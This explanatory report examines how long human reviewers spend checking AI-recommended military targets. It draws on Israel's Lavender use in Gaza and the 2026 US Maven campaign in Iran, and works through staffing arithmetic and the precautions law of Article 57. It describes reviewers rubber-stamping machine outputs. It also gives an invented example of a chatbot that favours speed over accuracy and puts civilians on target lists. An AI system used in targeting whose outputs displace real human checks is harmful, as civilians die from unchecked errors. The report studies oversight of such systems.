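# Human review of AI targeting recommendations: how much time is enough?

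## What is a human reviewer of AI-recommended targets asked to do?

Targeting is the military term for choosing what to attack and with what. Staff set the aims of an operation, look for people and objects whose loss would hurt the enemy, attack some of them and assess the damage. In several armed forces, software now helps find targets by sorting phone records, drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages, and recommending particular people, buildings or vehicles. A person then has to check each recommendation before anyone acts on it. The value of that check became a matter of public dispute after intelligence officers told reporters that some checks during the war in Gaza took about twenty seconds.

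An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, leaving the decision to a person. A recommendation is a person or object that the system proposes as a target. A review is a person's check of one recommendation, ending in approval, rejection or a request for more information. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software back to the 1970s, when it relied heavily on hand-written decision trees. Developers now train it on large amounts of data instead, and it learns patterns that nobody wrote down. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts the military versions by whether they describe a situation, predict what may happen or prescribe a course of action. One product can do all three. The US military's Project Maven began as a way to find objects in drone footage.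 Israel's Lavender, according to press reports, rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants.

An autonomous weapon differs from a decision-support system because, once someone activates it, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Weapons have long had some autonomy. Nineteenth-century naval mines exploded on contact, and homing torpedoes change course to hit a moving ship (Georgia Tech, 2026). According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), much of the practical difference is in how a mistake leads to a death. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system kills nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it.

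So the label "decision support" is accurate only to the extent that people properly review the recommendations. The same equipment can also be either decision support or an autonomous weapon, depending on its mode. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an auto-fire mode, in which it engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun add that a decision-support system can effectively become an autonomous weapon if its operators passively approve whatever it recommends.

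### From data to attack

A recommendation can be wrong for several unrelated reasons, and one reviewer can detect only some of them. The legal scholar Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates the stages at which an error can enter. He offers them as a way to analyse the process, not as a description of how any army runs it.

The process starts with legal qualification, in which lawyers and senior commanders define the class of people or objects the force may lawfully attack, such as all active members of a certain armed group. If they wrongly include people who are legally civilians, civilians will die even if every later stage works perfectly. The lawyers and commanders could notice this error, but a reviewer with one name on the screen usually takes the definition as given. Wolf finds few signs that states want AI to do legal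 qualification.

The force then needs a method of classification, a way to sort individuals into targets and non-targets. Soldiers can classify people on meeting them, analysts can do it from a file, or software can propose a classification for a person to confirm. Each method has its own error rate. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why a method that uses AI must wrongly identify more civilians as targets than a purely human one. To find out whether it does, whoever tests the system and approves its use has to compare the methods over many cases.

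Someone then has to choose the features by which to classify people. Sometimes a feature itself makes a person a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. More often it is a proxy, which only tends to accompany being a target. A uniform is a very good proxy in a war between regular armies. Where fighters wear no uniform, the software has to combine many weak proxies. Press reports on Gaza mention frequent changes of phone or address, and membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant. In Wolf's made-up example, a person with all ten features in a set has a 90 per cent probability of being a target. With nine, the probability is 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which feature is missing.

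Somebody must then decide how high a probability is enough, which means trading false positives against false negatives. A false positive is a civilian or civilian object that the system wrongly recommends as a target. A false negative is a real target that it misses. Wolf imagines a strict setting under which only one recommendation in a hundred is a civilian, but the system misses half of all the real targets. A looser setting would find more fighters but also recommend more civilians.

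Error rates of this kind are easy to misread, because "rate of false positives" can mean the share of civilians whom the software wrongly flags or the share of its recommendations that are civilians, and the two can differ widely. If a region holds a million civilians and ten thousand fighters, and the software flags 1 per cent of the civilians and 90 per cent of the fighters, the list will contain 10,000 civilians and 9,000 fighters. A reviewer who has heard only that the software is wrong about one civilian in a hundred would not know that more than half of the names are mistakes. The reviewer would not learn this by reading the files one at a time either, since each of those civilians does show the features the software looks for. The people who could notice are those who test the system against known cases.

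The reviewer is involved only at the classification stage. The software applies the features to its data and produces a recommendation, which the person confirms or rejects. New errors can arise at this stage if the software malfunctions or if its training data do not fit the place where it is used. For instance, if most of the fighters in the training data came from one ethnic group, the software may treat membership of that group as a sign of being a fighter.

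Wolf describes two ways a reviewer might catch a false positive. The first is a plausibility test, in which the reviewer looks at the proposed target and some of the data behind it and judges whether it looks right. Wolf thinks it unlikely that a person could retrace the whole calculation, especially under military time pressure. The second is to check a feature the software has not used, such as whether the person is a man when the armed group has no known female operatives. Wolf calls the share of false positives that the reviewer catches the detection rate. If 100 out of 1,000 recommendations are civilians and the reviewer catches 60, then 40 civilians stay on the list, compared with all 100 if the reviewer approves everything.

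*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, depicts one such review. Christo, a fictional man, scores seven on a ten-point scale of how likely he is to belong to the enemy force, and seven is the cut-off. The evidence includes two Facebook posts that the software classed as potentially endorsing the enemy, six calls to members of the enemy force and three trips near one of its bases. The analyst has three minutes, which is not enough to check the machine translations, and confirms the score without looking at the remaining evidence. Airwars wrote the story to show a check going wrong, so it illustrates the task but is not evidence of how often checks go wrong in this way.

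The analyst's behavior is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Any contradicting evidence would have been in the unopened part of the file.

In the last stage, identification and location, someone has to find the person on the list and confirm that they have the right one. Wolf points out that a soldier who meets an enemy in the field only has to judge whether that person is a member of the group. When a system picks names from a database, this becomes two judgements, because a person may be classified as a member long before anyone knows where they are. Identification relies on proxies, above all a mobile phone, which someone else may be carrying. Buildings can be misidentified too. During the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building;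 nobody had judged the embassy to be a lawful target. The people who could notice this sort of error are those watching the place shortly before the attack, and they may never have seen the file behind the classification.

### The checks before an attack

An official who says that a human approves every target and a critic who replies that the human took seconds may be talking about different checks. Human review can include at least five, and the staff who carry them out vary between armed forces.

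| Check | What the person has to settle | Who typically does it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the classification | Does this person or object belong to the class of lawful targets? | Intelligence analyst |
| Confirming identity and location | Is this the same person or object, and is it here now? | Analyst or crew watching the place |
| Estimating civilian harm | How many civilians might the attack hurt, and what might it destroy? | Targeting staff |
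| Legal advice | Would this attack be lawful? | Legal adviser |
| Final approval | Should the attack go ahead, given all of the above? | Commander with the authority to order it |

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) separates several of these tasks. It treats estimating civilian harm as a distinct task and requires a legal assessment before any engagement. It also warns that the word "target" does not by itself mean that forces may lawfully attack. In a reservation to the document, the United States noted that its own doctrine requires intelligence staff, operations staff and a legal adviser to review targets.

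The checks are based on three principles of the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires the parties to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military targets, and to attack only the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the practical steps that planners and commanders must take to spare civilians. One of these is verification, which means doing everything feasible to confirm that a target is lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned a report, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. In its observations on the report, the ICRC says that people may use software to inform these legal judgements but must make the judgements themselves.

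Accounts differ on how much later checks make up for a weak early one. An article in JUSTICE, a magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, says the Israeli military uses its AI systems only in the early, intelligence-gathering phase. It says other staff then corroborate the intelligence, and legal advisers verify the facts as well as the law. By contrast, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues from reported Israeli practice that such systems increasingly influence the identification, selection and nomination of targets, which are core parts of the process.

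Both accounts could be partly right. Even software used only at the start determines which names later reviewers will look at, and Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. A lawyer who receives a file listing a man as a fighter can judge whether an attack on a fighter in that house would be lawful. But the lawyer adds protection against the man being wrongly listed only by bringing in evidence that did not come from the software, or by sending the file back.

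### Review time and process time

The time available for review depends a good deal on the kind of attack. A weapons store may stay put for months, while a truck being loaded may leave in ten minutes. Deliberate targeting covers attacks that staff plan in advance, and dynamic targeting covers targets that appear or move at short notice. An AI recommendation can feed into either. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* describes dynamic targets as those that staff identify too late, or do not select in time, for the deliberate process. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* used to call the two kinds "planned" and "immediate", which is perhaps clearer.

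Review time is the time one person spends on one recommendation before deciding, while process time runs from the recommendation to the attack, including every other check and any waiting. In the Airwars story, the review time is at most three minutes, but the process continues afterward as a commander signs off, a drone flies to the site, and an analyst watches the trucks arrive.

Claims about speed often don't specify whether they mean the whole targeting process or only the human review. Holland Michel reports estimates that the time needed to search for, recognise and analyse a target could fall from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. That would shorten the process but not necessarily the review. If software saves two hours of searching, a commander could in principle give the reviewer ten minutes of that time. The ICRC worries that a faster tempo will instead leave too little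 time for deliberation.

A twenty-second review does not mean the whole decision took twenty seconds, since other staff may have spent hours on the same target before or after. But a long process does not mean the review was careful either. If a name sits on a list for three weeks after a twenty-second approval and nobody reopens the file, staff have still spent only twenty seconds considering whether the person is a fighter.

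## How long have reviews taken in recent wars?

The twenty-second figure comes from one Israeli intelligence officer. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, draws on the accounts of six unnamed officers who served in the war in Gaza and worked directly with AI that recommended people to attack. One of them, a senior officer called B., said he spent about twenty seconds on each person and reviewed dozens a day.

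Retellings have made this look like more evidence than it is. A follow-up from the same outlet, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, describes "intelligence officers", in the plural, spending twenty seconds. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had also shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation. But others besides B. also described how little the check involved, and that matters more than the exact number of seconds.

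### What the officers said about Gaza

For an alleged junior militant, the reviewer had to confirm only that the person was male. The armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women, so the army assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one, which suggests he was listening to recordings. The reviewer did not have to ask why Lavender had picked the person or look at the intelligence behind the score.

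Twenty seconds may well be enough to tell whether a voice is male. But the check could not show whether a man was a civilian, and according to B., most of Lavender's mistakes involved civilian men. A Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the air force then bombed that man at home with his family. Wolf's detection rate, the share of false positives that a reviewer catches, would have been zero for these errors however long the reviewer listened.

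The officers said that Lavender was at first an auxiliary tool, and B. recalled checks for machine errors. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred recommendations and found that 90 per cent of the people were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists wholesale. The officers date the practice that followed to the early stages of the war, and it did not apply to senior commanders. One officer, who defended the system, said that verifying a senior commander was worth an analyst's time but that for a junior militant "you don’t want to invest manpower and time in it".

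Before the war, by these accounts, an army officer seeking approval to attack one person had to cross-check the evidence that the person was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and contact details, and find out when he was at home. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen people. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a target regardless of rank, and the list grew to tens of thousands.

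Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. This figure is not the number whom reviewers approved or the number killed. B. described it as a peak, because the total rose and fell with the score required for marking someone. On days with too few targets, he said, the army attacked people with lower scores. At times it also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the lists then filled up with police and civil defence workers.

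The sample check found that about 10 per cent of recommendations were wrong, which on a list of 37,000 would mean about 3,700 people. The true number could be a good deal higher. The check measured Lavender's accuracy at one moment, and lowering the threshold would normally add more civilians to the list. Also, a source who had worked with the team that trained the software said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct results.

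An attack required more than the male check. B. said permission also depended on an examination of the expected civilian harm, and someone had to find the person. The officers describe these steps as cursory too. Two of them said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without weighing the individual case. Tracking software alerted an officer when a marked person entered his home. One source said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking list in a day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. Spending even twenty seconds on each of them would have taken 6 hours and 40 minutes. Abraham also reports that bombs sometimes hit a house when the target was not inside, because officers had not confirmed in real time that he was there.

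### The military's reply and later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes much of this. In its reply to questions from the Guardian, the IDF denies using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It describes the "system" in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack. Under its directives, analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. Staff must also assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target.

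Some evidence from inside the military contradicts the first of these denials. In a 2023 presentation, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that uses surveillance data to rate how likely people are to belong to a militant group. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. In footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture, the commander of the unit's AI centre also insisted that people make the final decisions.

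The two sides' accounts of the review contradict each other less directly than they seem to, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. A rule that an analyst must examine every target independently doesn't specify how long the examination lasts or what it covers, and the IDF's reply gives no duration. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible, and asks whether anyone analyzes a target a second time before it goes to the team that handles the strike.

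The best later evidence on that question comes from a Washington Post investigation, published in December 2024 and based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. The Post reported that early in the war, about 300 soldiers staffed a targeting centre around the clock. Many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and from the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other sites. Vetting one recommendation could take from three minutes to five hours. Even the shortest of these reviews is nine times as long as B.'s.

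But the same article also supports B. At the start of the war, the military cut the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence required to back up a Lavender prediction from two to one. An intelligence officer told the newspaper that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another person said that halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but "then they sometimes cut all the work", and that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

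One former senior military official told the Post that the reports later sent to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human analysts. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but a commander who wanted to examine the software's recommendations more closely would not have known which ones they were.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) call the reports of very short reviews "likely incorrect", citing the Post, in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how American military cadets respond to AI advice. This goes further than the Post's article, which reports both the longer reviews and the male-only checks. Kahn and her co-authors suggest that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. That may be right, but it doesn't rule out short reviews, since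 a commander who is content with 90 per cent accuracy has less reason to require long ones.

Some reviews of alleged junior militants probably took only seconds early in the war. Sources described such checks to two news organisations, but the sources are anonymous, so some may have spoken to both. It is much less clear how common these reviews were. Human Rights Watch says it has not been possible to document when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

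### Did the number of targets force reviewers to hurry?

One of Abraham's officers said that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target", meaning to build a proper case against each person. A simple formula gives a rough test of this:

time per target = reviewers × hours ÷ targets

The result is an upper limit on the average, reached only if the reviewers do nothing else during those hours and only one person looks at each target. If two people reviewed each target, each would have half as much time for it.

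Reviewing 37,000 recommendations for twenty seconds each takes 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. One person working eight hours a day would need 26 days. If the 300 soldiers at the targeting centre the Post described worked eight-hour shifts, with 100 on duty at any moment, they would need about two hours. The soldiers certainly had other work, but the same method can be used to estimate how much time longer reviews would have taken.

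| Review time | Working hours for 37,000 recommendations | Time needed with 100 people always on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 18.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 15 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 77 days |

The officer was right that nobody could have built a five-hour case against every person on the list in the first weeks. But even a tenth of the soldiers, spending three minutes on each person, would have finished in about eight days.

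B.'s own account also suggests that the short reviews reflected a decision about how much staff time a junior militant was worth, more than a shortage of hours. If "dozens" meant sixty reviews a day, at twenty seconds each they took up twenty minutes of his day. He may have been very busy with other things, but the length of the list doesn't explain why each person on it got twenty seconds and not two minutes. B. said that the short check became the protocol once staff found that Lavender was right most of the time. He also described superiors shouting at officers to bring them more targets.

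More targets mean less time to review each one if staffing doesn't keep up. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the new system generated 100 a day, the Post reported. That is 730 times as many, so if the team stayed the same size, an analyst who used to spend a full working week on each target would have a little over three minutes.

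### The campaign against Iran

Officials have published many target counts for the war in Iran, but not how long anyone spent reviewing a target. The US air and missile campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 alongside Israeli strikes. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and is built by the software company Palantir.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, explains how people use Maven. The software combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map, and marks possible targets with yellow boxes. The user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same program. Analysts are still responsible for checking the AI's labels, a step CSIS describes as quick and straightforward.

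According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. The figure for the first four days comes from a statement that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made in June 2026 in a lawsuit over a Mississippi power plant that supplies the data centres of Elon Musk's xAI. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) quotes Stanley's statement that xAI's Grok model had helped forces deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets". Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes the statement as a sworn declaration and gives the period as 96 hours.

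Stanley was trying to persuade a court that closing the plant would harm national security, so he had a strong reason to stress what Grok contributed, and he did not explain how operators had used it. The count is better supported. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) records that the US military had already announced more than 2,000 targets in four days in March.

Airwars put the American and Israeli total at about 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours. Part of this is an estimate, since Israel had announced 500 targets on the first day and Airwars assumed it continued at that rate. In Gaza, Israel announced 11,000 targets in the first 23 days, or 478 a day. The US-led coalition against the Islamic State took six months to hit about 3,000. The only comparable pace Airwars found was in Lebanon in September 2024, where Israel announced 1,600 targets in one day before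 slowing down sharply.

For the first 38 days of the war, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets for the United States, and The Jerusalem Post reports an Israeli military count of around 4,000. The total is about 17,000.

| Who attacked | Period | Targets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
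| United States | First 4 days | 2,000 | 500 |
| United States and Israel | First 100 hours | About 4,000 (partly estimated) | About 1,000 |
| United States | 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |
| Israel | 38 days | About 4,000 | About 105 |

These target counts can understate how much work reviewers had. The Israeli military counted a whole base as one target, and its 4,000 targets had about 6,700 separate components. A reviewer may have had to check each building on a base. The counts also leave out the recommendations that reviewers rejected, which took time to review too.

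The date of an attack doesn't show when the target was reviewed. Just Security writes that the United States "selected" more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, while CSIS writes that Maven helped to strike them. The difference matters because staff can review a radar station or a missile base months before a war begins. Neither source says how many of the first day's targets came from existing lists. One place hit that day was a primary school in Minab, a mistake that officials have tentatively attributed to outdated maps and human error. A slower pace of attacks doesn't necessarily mean more careful review, either. After the tenth day the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, which mentions that aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest.

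### What commanders said about speed

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI could turn processes that had taken hours or even days into seconds. In the same statement, quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), he said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee much the same about who makes those decisions.

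Cooper's predecessor, General Michael Kurilla, was more specific about volume. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN article by Lyngaas, quotes him as saying that Central Command had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", with room for more. If Kurilla meant dynamic targeting in the doctrinal sense, staff could not have reviewed these targets months earlier, but he may just have meant "quickly".

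None of these officials said how long a person spends on one recommendation. The closest published figure for either country is the Post's range of three minutes to five hours in Gaza, which comes from the newspaper's reporting rather than an official record.

Claims that targeting takes seconds are mostly about process time, so they don't show that the human check takes seconds. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* gives an example from the exercises in which the US Army developed Maven. In late 2020 an algorithm spotted an inflatable tank in a satellite image, and passing the target to a Marine missile system took 743 minutes. By 2024 units could pass a target in under one minute. Units had become much faster at passing information to one another, but these times don't measure how long anyone looked at the image.

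In an interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and about 3 per cent analysing it. Taken literally, a 100-minute job included three minutes of analysis. If software did all the collecting, the job would be finished 33 times as fast, and the analyst would still have the same three minutes. The tenfold rise in targets per day therefore does not prove that people scrutinised each one less.

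It doesn't prove that they kept up their standards either. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour because people can validate the AI's labels, but it gives no figures for how long this takes or how many errors they catch. Klare reports that many analysts expect more errors as review time shrinks, but he also gives no figures for review time in Iran.

### What twenty people could review

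Without review times, the next best measure is how many people shared the work. The best-known staffing figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and watched one of the exercises, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets.

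Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She adds that Army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. The exercises had not achieved this rate.

If 20 people made 1,000 decisions in an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Probasco doesn't say that the same 20 people would make all of them, so this only shows what the goal would mean for a cell of that size. At ten minutes per decision, the Army would need 167 people working at once to meet the goal.

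The first day in Iran is a less extreme case. Twenty people working 24 hours without sleep to review 1,000 targets would have at most 29 person-minutes (minutes of one person's work) for each target. If each person worked an eight-hour shift, they would have just under ten. That time would have to cover every human check between the recommendation and the attack, including the estimate of civilian harm and the legal advice. If they divided it evenly among the five checks described earlier, each check would get less than two minutes.

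The figure of 20 staff comes from exercises, not from the Iran campaign, and the officials who praised Maven's speed did not say how many people reviewed targets during that campaign. CSIS puts the number of Maven users at roughly 80,000, but this includes people in many commands and many kinds of job. Without the number of reviewers, almost any review time is compatible with 1,000 targets.

| Reviewers | Time each person works | Time per target for 1,000 targets |
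|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour | 72 seconds |
| 20 | 8 hours | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 30 days of 8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 2,000 | 8 hours | 16 hours |

The fourth row covers the possibility that staff spent about a month before the war preparing the targets. The last row uses the size of the 2003 cell, though many of its members presumably did work other than review.

To work out the real average review time, an outsider would need to know how many people reviewed targets, over what period, and how many recommendations they rejected. The Pentagon could publish an average without revealing any particular target, although staff numbers might be sensitive.

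The pressure on review time is likely to grow. CSIS cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Project Maven, who said that large language models make targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from image-recognition software. If the extra speed brought the same 20 people five times as many recommendations, their ten minutes per target would fall to two. Lyngaas notes that more data has so far meant more humans to review and approve potential targets. But Maven is best known for doing with 20 people what used to take 2,000, and an army that cuts its staff that far can't give each target the same amount of human attention unless most of the old staff never reviewed targets.

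## What do the rules on precautions in attack require?

The main legal rules on checking a target are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is lawful, and must take several other steps to spare civilians. Article 57 sets no minimum time for a review, so the time required depends on what "feasible" means and on how much doubt may remain when they approve the attack.

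### Which states do the rules bind?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I does not apply as a treaty rule to the campaign against Iran or to Israel's attacks in Gaza, because a treaty binds only the states that have joined it. Israel has not joined the Protocol, and the United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it.

All three states still have to follow customary law, the rules that states generally observe because they believe the law requires it. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the rules on conducting hostilities exist in customary law alongside the Protocol, and the customary versions cover both wars between states and wars against armed groups.

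The United States accepts most of Article 57 as customary law. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) names two relevant rules whose customary status the United States disputes: the duty to choose the least harmful of several possible objectives, and the presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

### The seven duties

A talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) divides Article 57 into seven components. Only a few words in the article concern time.

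| Duty | What the attacker must do | Words about time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant care | Take care to spare civilians in all military operations | "Constant" |
| Verification | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful | None |
| Means and methods | Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics | None |
| Proportionality | Refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm | None |
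| Cancelling or suspending | Stop if the target turns out to be unlawful or the harm excessive | Applies once this "becomes apparent" |
| Warning | Warn civilians effectively, unless circumstances do not permit | "Advance" |
| Choice of objective | Among objectives with a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least | None |

**Constant care** is the broadest duty because it covers all military operations, including troop movements before any fighting, while the other six concern attacks. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that it therefore has legal force of its own and is not just a preamble. A reviewer can't fulfill it by studying one file, because it concerns how the whole unit works over time.

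Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, suggests that on a generous reading, constant care includes learning from the software's earlier mistakes. In one of his invented examples, officers under pressure write urgent prompts to a chatbot they use to analyse targets. The model then prioritises speed over accuracy, and civilians end up on the target list. Testing had not revealed this problem, so Kwik treats the first mistakes as genuine accidents. He objects to letting them recur once the army could have found the cause, though he presents his proposed system of reporting and updating as best practice, not settled law.

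The duty of **verification** governs a review most directly. The attacker has to establish that the target is not a civilian or civilian object, that it does not have special protection (such as that given to hospitals), and that it meets the definition of a military objective. Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage where an error can occur, including identification and location. Otherwise an army could carefully classify a factory and then lawfully bomb the wrong one because its pilots were flying too high to tell them apart.

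According to Quéguiner, the attacker need not own sophisticated surveillance equipment but must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available. Bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction. The attacker must also update the information if time passes between the planning and the attack, so a careful review can become outdated.

Verification is hard when a target appears suddenly. Quéguiner accepts that staff may then use a faster analysis based on criteria set in advance, as long as it still allows real precautions. He cites reports that in Iraq in 2003, American estimates of civilian harm usually worked well for planned targets but not for emerging ones, because there was no time to make the estimates precise enough.

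**The choice of means and methods** covers the weapon, the angle of attack and the time. In 1991 American pilots were told to attack bridges in Iraqi cities lengthwise, so that bombs falling short or long would land in the river rather than on houses. In 2003, US forces tried to bomb urban areas at night, when the streets were empty. To help with such choices, a reviewer would need to know who else is likely to be near the target, and when. Wolf notes that attacking people at home, as the Israeli military reportedly did, seems to maximise civilian harm and so raises a question about compliance with this duty even if every target is correctly identified.

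**Proportionality** requires estimates of the civilian harm and the military advantage. Schmitt and Schauss take "excessive" harm to mean a significant imbalance, not just slightly more harm than advantage. They would discount both estimates for uncertainty. If there is only a 60 per cent chance that a commander is in the house, the expected advantage falls, but the danger to the neighbours does not. Experts disagree about whether to discount the harm in the same way. The majority view in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of the law on cyber operations, is that an attacker who expects civilian harm must count it in full.

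Those who carry out an attack, as well as those who planned it, have a duty to **cancel or suspend** it when necessary. In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft had already struck a convoy several times when planners began to doubt that it was military. Quéguiner recounts that they suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. Its crew reported a mix of military and civilian vehicles, and NATO called off further attacks. Quéguiner writes that the planners were right to stop, but could still be liable for not having had these doubts before the first strike.

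**Warning** is the only duty for which legal authorities have discussed actual lengths of time. A UN commission of inquiry noted Israeli warnings in Lebanon in 2006 that reportedly came only two hours before a threatened attack, and said that attackers must consider whether people can physically react in time. A warning can also come too early. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities eleven days before it attacked Belgrade's television tower, and by the time of the attack nobody took the threat seriously. In both cases the test was whether the time served its purpose, and it seems sensible to judge review time the same way. A reviewer would rarely handle warnings for an attack on one person, since a warning would let that person escape.

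The rule on **choice of objective** applies when several targets offer a similar advantage. An army that wants to cut telephone links should attack a remote transmission line rather than an exchange in a city, if either would do. A reviewer who sees one recommendation at a time can't make this comparison, however long each review lasts, so someone has to look at the alternatives together.

### Who plans or decides?

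The duty to verify targets falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which may not include an analyst who confirms a name on a screen. Switzerland complained at the drafting conference that the phrase might burden junior personnel with their superiors' responsibilities. Most delegations nevertheless wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat, where a low-ranking officer may have to decide (Jensen, 2020, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*).

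An analyst whose approval puts someone on a list for attack is arguably making part of the decision. Even if the analyst isn't, the commander has to verify the target and can do so only through other people's work. In the chain of responsibility Quéguiner describes, intelligence staff are responsible for unreliable information, and commanders are responsible if they make a bad decision on good information through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

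Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof of a fighter pilot who can't see the target because of bad weather. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the staff who validated the target, and never examines the intelligence. This is normal and can be lawful, but someone earlier in the process must have done the checking the pilot relies on.

### How much doubt is too much?

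Article 50 of the Protocol provides that in case of doubt, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Read literally, these presumptions would rule out an attack whenever there is any doubt. Schmitt and Schauss reject this reading because states have always attacked targets despite some doubt. The drafters discussed how to make the presumption clearer but never settled how much doubt triggers it.

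Later attempts to define the threshold vary. The United Kingdom applies the presumption only in cases of "substantial doubt", and adds that it does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. A manual on air and missile warfare, written by experts at Harvard's programme on humanitarian policy, sets the threshold at the amount of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back. ICRC guidance from 2009 lists factors to consider, including the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause. Urgency can therefore justify acting on less certainty, though it would be harder to invoke for a man who has been on a list for three weeks.

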